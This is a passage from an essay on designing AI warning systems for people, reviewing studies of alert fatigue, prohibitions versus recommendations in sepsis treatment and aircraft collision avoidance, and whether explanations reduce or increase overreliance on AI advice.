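| | Informed dismissal | Random dismissal |
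|---|---|---|
| False alarms dismissed | 40 of 49 | 31 of 49 |
| True warnings dismissed | 2 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Total dismissed | 42 of 67 | 42 of 67 |
| Loss if a harm is four units | 17 | 62 |

Obeying every warning would lose 49 units, so the first group improves on the system and the second makes its results worse. To tell the two groups apart, the company has to find out which warnings were true. It can have experts review a random sample of cases, as Nanji and colleagues did, including warnings that people obeyed. The experts should not know what the person decided, or they may just agree with it. They should also analyse each type of warning separately, since an average would have hidden the kidney alerts.

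True warnings may be so rare that such a sample contains few of them. In that case, a security team can plant harmless imitation attacks among the real alerts and count how many the analysts catch. A hospital can run the same test in a simulation, but should not put false alerts in real patients' records.

Even people who dismiss warnings at random may not be fatigued. If the harm is mild enough, they are right to ignore every warning from this detector, and the company should improve the detector before blaming them. The company can check whether they are right by applying the earlier rule for when to obey, using the burden of what people are actually asked to do, such as a quick look at the patient.

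A more specific sign of fatigue is that people dismiss more warnings of the same quality when they have recently had many others. The company can compare how often people dismiss similar warnings after quiet and busy hours, or at the start and end of a shift. Very fast dismissals are weaker evidence, because people can recognise a repeated warning at a glance. Surveys of trust are also a poor substitute for this comparison. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) found only a weak link between how much 300 people said they trusted an AI adviser and how often they followed its advice.

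Busy hours can also bring harder cases and fewer staff, so the best way to test whether the number of warnings affects how staff respond is to change that number. Repeated warnings are a good place to start because they can be removed without hiding any new danger. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* describes a children's intensive care unit where more than half of the sepsis alerts were repeats. A hospital could remove the repeats in half of its wards, chosen at random. If staff in those wards then respond to more of the true alerts, the number of alerts was part of the problem. If they don't, the hospital should instead check the detector's precision, whether staff know what to do after an alert, and whether the alerts add anything to what staff had already noticed.

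## Choosing between a prohibition and a recommendation

People who believe a warning may still not know what to do next if it only prohibits one action and doesn't recommend another. This hardly matters when the only choice is whether to hang up the phone, but a great deal when a doctor has 15 treatments to choose from.

### How much each one narrows the choice

Information theory measures information in bits, where one bit halves the number of possibilities. Suppose each of the 15 treatments is equally likely to be the best. Naming the best one conveys log₂ 15, or about 3.9 bits. Ruling out three leaves 12 and conveys log₂ (15/12), or about 0.3 bits. With only two options, forbidding one is the same as recommending the other, and either message conveys one bit.

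People usually favour some options over others. If the options ruled out had a combined probability *p* of including the best one, the prohibition conveys −log₂ (1 − *p*) bits. A warning against an action conveys about 3.3 bits if the person thought that action 90% likely to be the best, but less than 0.1 bits if they thought it only 5% likely. A prohibition therefore conveys a lot of information when it stops people from doing what they were about to do, as when the divine sign stopped Socrates halfway out of his seat.

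Some systems, such as a guardrail that checks each action a software agent proposes, issue prohibitions one at a time. If only one of 15 options is acceptable and the agent tries them in random order, the guardrail will block seven on average before the agent finds it. If four are acceptable, it will block about two.

These figures all apply only when the message is correct. Someone who follows a wrong recommendation always takes a bad option, while someone who follows a wrong prohibition loses one good option and may still find another.

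### An experiment with sepsis treatment

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of advice in an experiment with 228 US critical care physicians. The AI system advised on how to treat sepsis, unlike the hospital alerts that detect it. Each doctor read four to six written cases, adapted from real patients' records and chosen for their difficulty. For each case, the doctor picked a plan for the next four hours from 14 to 16 options, which combined different amounts of fluid with different uses of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

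Five specialists had already rated every option without seeing the AI's advice. In each case, between one and four options had the highest rating, and choosing any of them counted as optimal.

The researchers randomly assigned each doctor to one of three kinds of advice: the treatment with the lowest predicted risk of death, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. They hoped a doctor leaning towards a plan marked "avoid" would look at the patient again. Each doctor also decided one case without advice.

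| Advice | Information if correct (15 equally likely options) | Optimal choices if doctors always obeyed | Optimal choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | – | 47.1% |
| Recommended treatment | 3.9 bits | 31.8% | 56.3% |
| Options to consider (three) | 2.3 bits | 31.2% | 47.9% |
| Options to avoid (three) | 0.3 bits | 43.2% | 42.9% |

Doctors who saw a recommendation chose significantly better than those who saw options to avoid (p = 0.002). The researchers had originally planned to compare the specialists' full seven-point ratings, where the difference was only just significant (p = 0.049). No kind of advice differed significantly from no advice. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a recommendation is better than a list of things to avoid, but only weak evidence that it is better than no advice.

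A list of options to avoid was the safest advice to follow blindly, because doctors who obeyed it still chose among a dozen or so remaining plans. But doctors who saw such a list did no better than if they had followed it blindly. In three of the six cases, the system rightly warned against poor plans, which doctors without advice chose only 5.2% of the time and doctors with the warnings chose 5.0% of the time. In the other three cases, the system wrongly warned against a good plan, and the warnings cut the share of doctors choosing it from 15.5% to 4.1%. The difference between these two effects was not statistically significant.

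### How doctors improved bad recommendations

The recommendations were optimal less than a third of the time, yet doctors who received them made optimal choices more than half the time. These doctors chose exactly the recommended plan 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for doctors without advice, so they did not simply ignore the recommendations. The increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones, which suggests some overreliance.

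Sivaraman and colleagues attribute the good results to what they call advice adaptation, in which a surprising recommendation leads a doctor to reconsider the case and move towards the recommended plan without fully accepting it. They looked at plans one step away from the recommended one, such as the same amount of fluid with one vasopressor instead of none. When the recommendation was good, doctors chose these neighbouring plans less often than doctors without advice did (21.3% against 48.7%). When it was poor, they chose them more often (38.8% against 25.5%), and the neighbouring plans were far more likely to be optimal than plans further away.

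In one case, a 63-year-old woman had a kidney infection and dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors who saw the AI's recommendation were 24 percentage points more likely than doctors without advice to choose a plan that added a vasopressor only if fluid did not work. The AI could not have suggested this plan, because none of its twelve possible plans was conditional.

A wrong prohibition turns a doctor's attention away from a good plan but, unlike a wrong recommendation, doesn't suggest another. Doctors who saw a wrong prohibition chose the neighbouring plans about as often as before. Of the doctors shown options to avoid, 23 wrote that they would rather be told what to do than what not to do. Doctors who saw a recommendation were more likely to say that the AI had given them an initial plan and had made them second-guess their own.

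In this experiment, the doctors who received the most direct advice reported the most rethinking. This counts against one argument for prohibitions, McPherran's suggestion that warnings leave Socrates' judgment intact whereas instructions would not.

The evidence for adaptation is weaker than the evidence for the difference in results. The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, and the increase in neighbouring plans under poor advice was not statistically significant on its own. There were also only six cases, so if good plans happened to lie next to the bad recommendations in a few of them, even a slight pull towards the AI's plan would have looked like skilled correction.

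The screen also gave reasons for the recommendation. It labelled the plan as low risk compared with other treatments and included a note that the advice was based on outcomes for 100 similar patients. The note may have made the recommendation more persuasive than it should have been, because those 100 patients were spread over twelve plans, an average of about eight per plan.

The two kinds of advice also differed in how many plans they named, since the recommendation named one and the options to avoid could include three. Doctors who saw options to consider also received positive advice, but they did about as well as doctors with no advice. One of them found it frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence. Sivaraman and colleagues therefore suspect that a single recommendation helped because it was simple. A test with exactly one forbidden plan would show how much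 of the difference comes from the prohibition itself.

Finally, the doctors treated patients only on paper, and the study used specialists' ratings in place of survival. The advice was also unusually weak. In an earlier test on the records of 6,928 patients, the researchers estimated that the same system's recommendations were better overall than the original doctors' decisions, but not in several kinds of complex case. With a more accurate system, doctors might do best to accept the recommendation unchanged.

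### The advice people prefer

Dalal and Bonaccio (2010), in *What types of advice do decision-makers prefer?*, point out that researchers had usually treated advice as a recommendation to choose a particular option. They compared this with recommendations against an option, information about the options, and guidance on how to decide, as well as with social support.

People generally wanted information about the options. According to The Psychologist, they also welcomed a recommendation to choose a particular option in some circumstances, such as when they had asked an expert for one. Dalal and Bonaccio advise anyone who makes recommendations to include information with them. Few people ask for an AI warning before they get it, so on this evidence "choose X" with no further information may be unwelcome, even where it is more useful than "avoid Y".

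But people may prefer advice that does not help them decide well. In the sepsis experiment, doctors rated all three kinds of advice as about equally usable, although their decisions differed. Some warnings also leave almost no time to read information about the options.

### Collision alerts in aircraft

Airliners carry TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft and gives pilots instructions for avoiding a collision by changing height. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes the alerts, which typically come 20 to 40 seconds before a potential collision. Some are prohibitions, such as "do not climb" and "do not descend". Others order the pilot to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute, or at 2,500 if the danger grows. None of the alerts includes a reason for the direction.

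A prohibition can work here because there are few options. A pilot told not to descend can stay level or climb, and staying level is often enough. In March 2026 a military helicopter crossed the path of a United Airlines 737 that was descending towards an airport in Santa Ana, California. *FAA investigating close call* (Slayton, 2026) reports that the 737's pilots received an alert and immediately levelled off, and that the aircraft passed 525 feet apart vertically.

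If both aircraft are flying level at the same height, however, telling one "do not climb" and the other "do not descend" would let both fly straight on and collide. The system has to order one to climb and the other to descend, and each order is safe only if the other pilot does not move the same way. Pilots therefore cannot adapt their alerts the way the doctors adapted their recommendations.

### The Überlingen collision

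On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet were on conflicting paths over southern Germany. The controller in Zurich noticed late and told the Tupolev to descend. TCAS then instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

The Boeing's crew obeyed the alert, but the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller and kept descending, as FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* recounts. Eight seconds before the collision, TCAS issued the Tupolev's crew a command to climb faster. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, near Überlingen. *T154 / B752, en-route, Uberlingen Germany, 2002* reports that all 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

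The aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed their alerts. But the Tupolev's crew had contradictory instructions from a machine and a person, and neither instruction came with a reason that might have resolved the contradiction. The alert did not include the Boeing crew's order to descend. Lange's exception for disagreement between comparably reliable authorities would have been little help to a crew with seconds to decide which authority was better informed.

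*Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) notes that before the accident it was unclear whether an alert took precedence over a controller. Under the CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the British text of a European rule, pilots must now follow an alert immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Under international standards, they are expected to respond to a first alert within five seconds and to any later one within 2.5 seconds. Pilots must also never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to an alert.

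Pilots should heed the alert even when they can see another aircraft, because it may be the wrong one, especially at night. EASA, the European aviation regulator, warned that crews might read some flight manuals as permission to disregard an alert because of what they could see.

The rule applied in a close call near Nashville in April 2026. Williams reports in *Southwest Airlines jets involved in close call near Nashville* that a controller apparently turned one Southwest Airlines jet into the path of another that was taking off, then told the first to climb and moments later to descend. Both crews reported responding to their alerts.

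### How often pilots comply

Even with a clear rule, pilots often fail to fly the ordered manoeuvre exactly. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. It found 1,176 first alerts that lasted at least eight seconds, and judged the pilots' responses by two methods. The strict method checked only whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed. The other allowed five seconds for the pilot to react and accounted for how quickly an aircraft can change its vertical speed.

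| Eight seconds after the alert | Strict method | Method with allowances |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correctly | 38% | 55% |
| Flown in the opposite direction | 34% | 1% |

The large difference in the last row comes mainly from aircraft that were still moving in their original direction. The strict method counts an aircraft told to stop descending as disobeying if it is still descending, even if the pilot has begun to slow the descent. The 1% is therefore a better estimate of how often pilots actively do the opposite of the instruction. By 12 seconds, about 55% of the alerts still in force had correct responses under both methods.

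With the allowances, pilots correctly followed about 30% of orders to climb and 34% of orders to descend, but more than 60% of orders to level off. An order to level off resembles a prohibition, since it forbids any further climb or descent. But pilots usually receive it when they are approaching their assigned height and about to level off anyway, so its form may not explain the better compliance. The radar data were not detailed enough to assess the 144 alerts that were pure prohibitions.

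Disobeying orders reduced the safety margin. In the closest encounters, aircraft whose pilots followed an order to descend passed 407 feet above or below the other aircraft on average, while those whose pilots climbed instead passed within 60 feet on average. These averages come from only four and two cases, respectively.

The study did not examine why pilots failed to comply. Part of the reason may be that an exact manoeuvre is hard to fly at a moment's notice. A recommendation has an advantage over a prohibition here because a machine can help carry it out. Airbus offers a function that links TCAS to the autopilot and to the cockpit display that guides manual flying. "Do not climb" would give an autopilot a limit but no manoeuvre to fly.

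### When a prohibition is enough

A prohibition is enough when it leaves only one sensible thing to do. This is always true when there are two options, and it can be true when there are many if the alternative is obvious. For example, a customer who hangs up on a suspicious caller knows to ring the bank. The alternative will usually seem obvious to designers, so they should test whether it is obvious to the people who will get the warning.

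A prohibition also suits an emergency in which stopping is safe, because people can understand it quickly and the system does not have to identify the best course of action. If stopping is dangerous, as it is for two aircraft at the same height, people need an order to take a specific action. They also need to know beforehand whose orders take precedence.

When many options remain and there is time to think, the sepsis experiment supports having the system name one good option and letting the person change it. A system that can detect danger but cannot rank the alternatives should not make up a recommendation. It can still suggest a step that is safe in almost any case, such as calling a senior colleague before giving the drug.

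## Deciding whether to add an explanation, and what kind

An explanation gives people a way to judge whether the system is right. An explanation is useful if it leads them to dismiss more false warnings while still obeying the true ones. In several experiments, however, people who saw explanations accepted more of the system's advice whether or not it was correct.

### What each addition lets a person check

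Suppose an email program warns someone about a message that seems to come from their bank. The designer could add any of these to the warning:

| Addition | Example | What the person can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reason in words | "The link says 'protect your account' but leads to another website" | Whether the link leads elsewhere | Whether this is what triggered the warning |
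| The features that triggered the flag | Mismatched link: strong. Urgent wording: weak | Whether the email has these features, and whether they matter here | Whether the weights match how the model works |
| The evidence itself | The full address of the link | The address, against the bank's real one | Anything else the system considered |
| A confidence figure | "80% likely to be phishing" | Nothing in this email, only whether such figures prove right over many emails | Why the system is suspicious |
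| A contrast with a safe action | "A link to your bank's own site would not have set off this warning" | Whether the deciding detail has an innocent cause | Whether the safe version would really be safe |

A confidence figure, though not itself an explanation, competes with explanations for space on the screen.

Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of explanation in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, using a model that predicts which ward patients will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. In their example, the feature explanation gave a heavy weight to the amount of oxygen the patient was receiving. The rule listed conditions that together were enough to flag the patient, including a heart rate above 92 and a breathing rate above 20. The contrast, or counterfactual explanation, listed changes that would have taken the patient below the threshold: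 a slower heart rate, slower breathing, higher blood pressure and less oxygen.

That contrast would be dangerous as medical advice. Patients on extra oxygen tend to be sicker, so a lower oxygen figure reduces the model's estimate of risk, but turning down the oxygen could harm the patient. A contrast describes a change that would alter the system's output, but that change may not make the patient safer.

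### Empty explanations

Some explanations change what people do even though they contain no information. Ellen Langer and her colleagues demonstrated this in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978). An experimenter asked people who were about to use a photocopier to let them go first. When the favour was small, 60% agreed to a request without a reason and 94% agreed when the experimenter claimed to be in a rush. But 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone using a photocopier. When the favour was larger, 24% agreed with or without the empty reason, compared with 42% for the real one. People apparently paid attention to the reason once agreeing became more of a burden.

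Malin Eiband and colleagues tested the same idea on software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people used a prototype that recommended meals and gave a real explanation, an empty one or none. Participants trusted it about as much with empty explanations as with real ones. With about ten people per group, the study could easily have missed a difference. It also measured trust, which is a poor guide to compliance.

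A reason is evidence for a warning only if it would probably have been less convincing had the warning been false. A language model can write a fluent reason for almost any warning, so a reason can sound convincing even when it has no substance. If a model writes a convincing reason for 95% of true warnings and 90% of false ones, then in the earlier example, where 27% of warnings were right, a convincing reason should raise a person's estimate that the warning is right only to 28%.

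### The cost of checking

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge whether reviews were positive and answer law school admission test questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved people's results. Adding explanations did not improve them further, but made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

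In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues made an AI's advice less convenient to accept. Their 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than those who saw a suggestion and an explanation straight away, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most.

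*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, proposes that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against what they stand to gain from it. In five experiments with 731 people, an AI suggested the exit to a maze, and the explanation highlighted a path. The explanation reduced overreliance in hard mazes, where following the path to see whether it crossed a wall was much quicker than solving the maze, but not in easier ones. Overreliance also varied with how hard the explanation was to check and how much money was at stake.

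The hypothesis is that explanations help when they make checking advice worth the effort. Trusting advice takes no effort, but it leads to mistakes. Suppose advice is wrong one time in five, each mistake wastes ten minutes, and a check catches half of the mistakes. Checking then saves one minute on average (0.2 × 0.5 × 10), so it's worth doing only if it takes less than a minute. If the hypothesis is right, explanations would help most when an answer is hard to find but easy to verify, and little when people can't verify the explanations. People would also check more when mistakes matter more to them.

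*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., JAMA, 2023) reports a medical trial that fits the second prediction. The trial gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. The researchers deliberately biased some of the AI models, and the explanations highlighted the areas of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

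| Help from the AI | Change in diagnostic accuracy, from 73% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased models. Some of them highlighted areas unrelated to the diagnosis, which was a clue that something was wrong. But highlighting shows only which areas influenced the model's output. A clinician still has to work out how they influenced it, which may be harder than reading the X-ray without help.

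*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) describes an X-ray study with a better result. Marks on the image improved the accuracy of 117 emergency and internal medicine doctors but did not significantly help 106 radiologists. This also fits the hypothesis, since a mark saves a non-specialist a search that a radiologist can do quickly. However, the benefit appeared when the AI's advice was correct, so the marks may just have made the doctors more willing to accept the AI's advice in general.

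### When people could check but didn't

*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothesis less support. In this experiment, 218 people rated six fictitious applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Each page showed a CV and an algorithm's score for how well the applicant suited the job. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as work experience and final grade, had affected the score.

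When a score was too low, the bars in its chart were too low as well. One chart showed an applicant's English lowering their score, although participants could have seen further up the page that the CV described the applicant as fluent. Both groups moved away from the wrong scores, but participants who saw charts stayed closer to them than those who didn't. The charts made little difference when the scores were accurate. Participants who saw charts also rated their own understanding of the algorithm higher, at 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.58 for those who didn't.

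The effect was small, and Hunsicker and colleagues found it in an exploratory analysis after their main prediction about explanations had failed. Participants also had little reason to compare five bars with a CV, because a careless rating harmed nobody. The experiment still shows that putting what people need for checking on the same page may not be enough to get them to check.

Explanations may also make people feel less responsible for checking. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 people judged whether twelve used cars were worth more or less than $15,000 and could change their answers after seeing an AI's estimate. About half also saw which features had influenced the estimate. People who found the system more transparent also trusted it more and held it more responsible for the result. Those who trusted it more, or held it more responsible, switched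 more often from a right answer to a wrong one. Perceived transparency was also directly linked to fewer such switches, but the harmful links through trust and responsibility outweighed this benefit.

This evidence is about how transparent the system seemed to people, and seeing an explanation made it seem only modestly more transparent. Matschak and colleagues measured transparency, trust and responsibility in a survey after the task, so they had to assume which caused which. People may have first decided that the system was competent and then concluded that it was transparent.

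Experienced professionals may be open to persuasion too. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports research from Harvard, MIT and the University of Washington in which 228 experienced evaluators reviewed innovation proposals. The AI's recommendations led them to reject promising ideas that an expert panel had favoured, and adding explanations may have made their decisions worse than recommendations alone did.

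### Evidence one click away

The most direct test of low-effort checking, *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), gave people the evidence itself. It asked 208 people to judge an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of which were wrong. For each claim, participants could use the AI's verdict or do more research. Everyone saw how certain the AI was and could click to open the two documents behind its verdict. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third read neither.

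| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

All three groups used right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones, and the differences between groups were not significant. The explanations mainly saved people some reading. They did not measurably increase overreliance, perhaps because anyone who doubted an explanation could check the documents. The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one.

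All but three participants opened at least one document. In the earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. The difference is probably partly because the evidence was closer at hand, but participants in this study also had up to five minutes per claim and nothing else to do. Someone who sees a warning halfway through paying a bill might not open the evidence.

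Evidence that is easy to read can make the AI's verdict unnecessary. In early trials of the experiment, people read the documents and paid little attention to the AI, so the researchers had to change the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the AI's verdict. Readers can also misjudge evidence. The documents did not name their sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a source was respectable.

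Together, these experiments support the hypothesis that making checking easy helps if people have a reason to check and if what they look at would reveal a mistake. This is narrower than the original hypothesis.

### Phishing warnings

A warning can get more people to obey it without helping them understand it better. *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015) describes how Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues at Google redesigned Chrome's warning about insecure connections. They didn't achieve their goal of a warning that people understood well, but nearly 30% more users stayed safe. The team credited this to a layout that made the safe choice stand out.

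Newer phishing warnings explain what is wrong with a particular message. *APOLLO* (Desolda, Greco and Viganò, 2024) used a language model to detect phishing emails and write a reason for each warning. One warning pointed out that a link labelled "protect your account" led to a different website. The user can confirm this by looking at the link's address. Another said that a link led to a very new website, which nobody can confirm from the email alone.

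Twenty people each saw four of these warnings and rated how well they understood them. The average ratings ranged from 4.75 to 4.9 out of 5. They understood these warnings better than participants in an earlier study understood the ones in Chrome, Firefox and Edge, but felt no greater sense of risk. Nobody had to decide whether to click on a real link, so the ratings cannot show that the reasons would prevent fraud.

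One of the four emails was a genuine message from Facebook. The detector correctly classified it as legitimate, so the researchers had the language model write a false reason for a warning, based on a harmless detail. Participants' ratings of this warning, including how much they trusted it, did not differ significantly from their ratings of the true warnings. Twenty participants are too few to prove that the false and true warnings were equally convincing, but there was no sign in the ratings that the explanations helped people spot the false alarm.

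Desolda and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which warnings with handwritten explanations worked better than existing warnings in browsers and email programs. The email warnings also interrupted users before they could open the message, so the interruption may have caused some of the improvement. Explanations may also help simply because they differ from one email to the next, and people take longer to start ignoring warnings that keep changing.

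### When two explanations disagree

Different explanation methods can give different reasons for the same alert. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, asked 14 Australian intensive care clinicians how they would respond to such a disagreement. The clinicians saw a prototype that predicts when a patient will get worse, up to eight hours ahead. For one patient, two methods each listed the three main factors behind a correct alert. The vital sign that had set off the hospital's own alarm came first in one list and was missing from the other.

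The disagreement between the lists did not much trouble the clinicians, as long as the alert was accurate. Most would treat an explanation as a prompt to review the patient, which would be worthwhile whichever list was right. Six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. Three warned that ambiguous factors could cause confusion.

Their attitude is reasonable when obeying an alert means examining the patient, because the examination is a better check than either list. Using the list to choose a treatment would be riskier, as would dismissing a true alert because the listed factors looked wrong. Rahman and colleagues chose only cases with correct alerts, so the interviews do not show whether a strange explanation would help anyone recognise a false alarm.

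### Overrides that no clinician made

*Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, reports that overrides fell from 73.9% of diagnoses with minimal transparency to 14.9% of those with the highest level. No doctor made these overrides, so the figures don't show that doctors accept advice more often when they can see the reasons for it.

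A language model wrote diagnoses for 6,689 past cases of heart and circulatory disease and rated its own confidence and transparency. A formula then scored each diagnosis based on the confidence rating, the length of the diagnosis and its similarity to the one in the hospital's records. Diagnoses that scored below a threshold counted as overridden.

The formula set a lower acceptance threshold for diagnoses with higher transparency: 0.55 at the highest level, 0.65 at the middle level and 0.70 at the lowest. A diagnosis that scored 0.60 therefore counted as accepted if the model had rated its own transparency at the highest level, and as overridden otherwise.

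The model also tended to give high transparency ratings to the diagnoses it was most confident about. More than half of the diagnoses rated minimal for transparency had the lowest confidence rating, and about two-thirds of those in the top transparency group had the highest. The table separates the two ratings. Its last row is a new calculation from the published figures that gives every transparency group the same mix of confidence levels.

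| Model's stated confidence | Minimal transparency | Moderate | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 74% | 49% | 15% |
| 70–79% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| 80–89% | 55% | 50% | 42% |
| 90–99% | 0% | 8% | 1% |
| Same mix of confidence in every group | 38% | 37% | 30% |

The gap shrinks from 59 percentage points to about eight, and the different thresholds could explain the rest. A few cells contain very few cases, so the last row is approximate.

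If a system gives clear reasons mainly in easy cases, doctors will accept its explained alerts more often than its unexplained ones, even if they never read the reasons. To measure the effect of the explanations, a hospital has to choose at random which alerts include one.

### Choosing not to know

People may also avoid an explanation because they would rather not know what it contains. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers for a US lender, with real loans of $10,000 at stake. In the main experiment, as described in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, each participant divided a loan between two unemployed borrowers, one of whom an AI had classified as high risk. About 80% chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when offered one.

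The experiment gave some participants a fixed 50-cent bonus and others a dollar if the loan was repaid, according to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager to see the prediction but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. This gap almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the borrowers' race and gender.

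When an explanation revealed that the AI had penalised borrowers who were female or not white, participants became more likely to override its profitable recommendation. If they skipped the explanation, they could follow the recommendation without facing the discrimination. Higher stakes therefore led to less checking here, contrary to the simple form of the cost hypothesis. The hypothesis can accommodate this if an uncomfortable discovery counts as a cost of checking. But many people skipped the explanation even when their bonus was fixed, so discomfort over profiting from bias can't fully explain why they did so.

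A second experiment removed the question of fairness. The AI rated a loan as high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap had caused the rating. They then learned that the borrower had spent that time studying full time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because a rating based on the gap would probably be too harsh. But the amount participants would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose only when the experimenter guided them through the reasoning, in which case it increased by 23.7%.

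Lange advises overruling a reliable system when you know something it probably did not consider. An explanation can reveal whether the system considered it, but Chan's participants did not realize this on their own. A warning could help by including a direct question, such as "Do you know a good reason for the gap in employment?"

An organisation should not assume that staff will read optional explanations, especially if their pay depends on the result. It can store the explanations and have someone with no stake in the decision examine a sample.

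### What clinicians ask for and what they do

Clinicians say they want reasons. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026), all 57 emergency and critical care clinicians surveyed rated transparency as important or very important. Seven of the 11 interviewed preferred a mock alert with a full explanation and a link to the evidence over a short recommendation. Brown and colleagues found that feature explanations, rules and contrasts all increased the trust of 39 nurses and physicians, and feature explanations had the strongest results. Nearly half wanted several kinds together. But the model had flagged every patient in that study as high risk, and an expert had confirmed that they looked high risk, so more trust was always the right response.

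Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed ten studies of how explanations affect clinicians' trust in AI. Explanations increased trust in five studies, had no effect in three and had mixed effects in two. In one of the ten, doctors and pharmacists in cancer care often skipped the explanations or used them only to confirm their first judgment. In another, 41 practitioners were more willing to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but no better at spotting the wrong ones.

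These findings are compatible if clinicians want an explanation to be available but don't plan to read it every time. One nurse told Darla and colleagues that a short explanation would be enough during clinical work, with a link to the studies for later. Seven of the clinicians Rahman and colleagues interviewed wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional. A hospital can reasonably offer such explanations, since clinicians may refuse to adopt a system that never gives reasons. But their preference isn't evidence that explanations will protect patients from the system's mistakes.

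### Choosing and testing an explanation

The best addition to a warning depends on what the recipient can check in the time available. For the suspicious email, a customer who knows the bank's real address needs only the link's full address. Another customer may need a sentence saying what is wrong with the link, plus a safe way to check, such as opening the bank's own app. A fraud investigator can use a list of features.

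If the system has no reason that anyone could check, it is more honest to give the warning alone than to add a fluent explanation from a language model. In the earlier calculation, a warning alone was also the better choice when ignoring a true warning would be catastrophic.

A useful test includes false warnings as well as true ones. The designer can assign people at random to a bare warning, a warning with an empty explanation such as "Our system detected a problem", or one with the real explanation. The designer then counts how many true and how many false warnings each group dismisses. If the empty explanation works as well as the real one, people are not using the real explanation's content.

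With about 100 people in each group and one false warning per person, such a test would usually detect a rise in correct dismissals from 40% to 60%. Detecting a small rise in wrongly dismissed true warnings takes far more people, but these mistakes matter more when the harm is severe. Participants should also lose something when they are wrong, such as part of their payment. Otherwise they will have as little reason to check as the people who rated fictitious job applicants.

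## Testing whether people understand or only obey

People can make good decisions with a warning system while understanding nothing about the danger. The customer who always followed the scam detector judged 90% of calls correctly instead of 80%, but might do no better than before on a phone without the detector. Hills's objection to moral deference relies on the same distinction between following good advice and understanding it.

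To find out whether people understand, a tester has to create situations in which understanding and obedience lead to different answers.

### Four tests

The tester should first measure how well people judge cases alone, and keep a comparison group that never gets the system. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines a system's effect on skill as the difference between how well people decide alone after using it and how well they would have decided had they never used it. Without the comparison group, the tester would credit the system with anything people learned from practice.

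| Test | People who understand | People who only obey | Another possible cause of a poor result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the system | Do better than people who never had it | Do no better than people who never had it, or worse | They stop trying |
| Present new kinds of case | Judge them correctly | Guess, or copy the answer to a similar old case | The new cases are harder |
| Insert wrong warnings | Reject these and still obey the right ones | Obey both | They have no time to check |
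| Ask for the next flag, and why | Predict it and give the right reason | Guess, or give a wrong reason | The system flags things for reasons unrelated to the danger |

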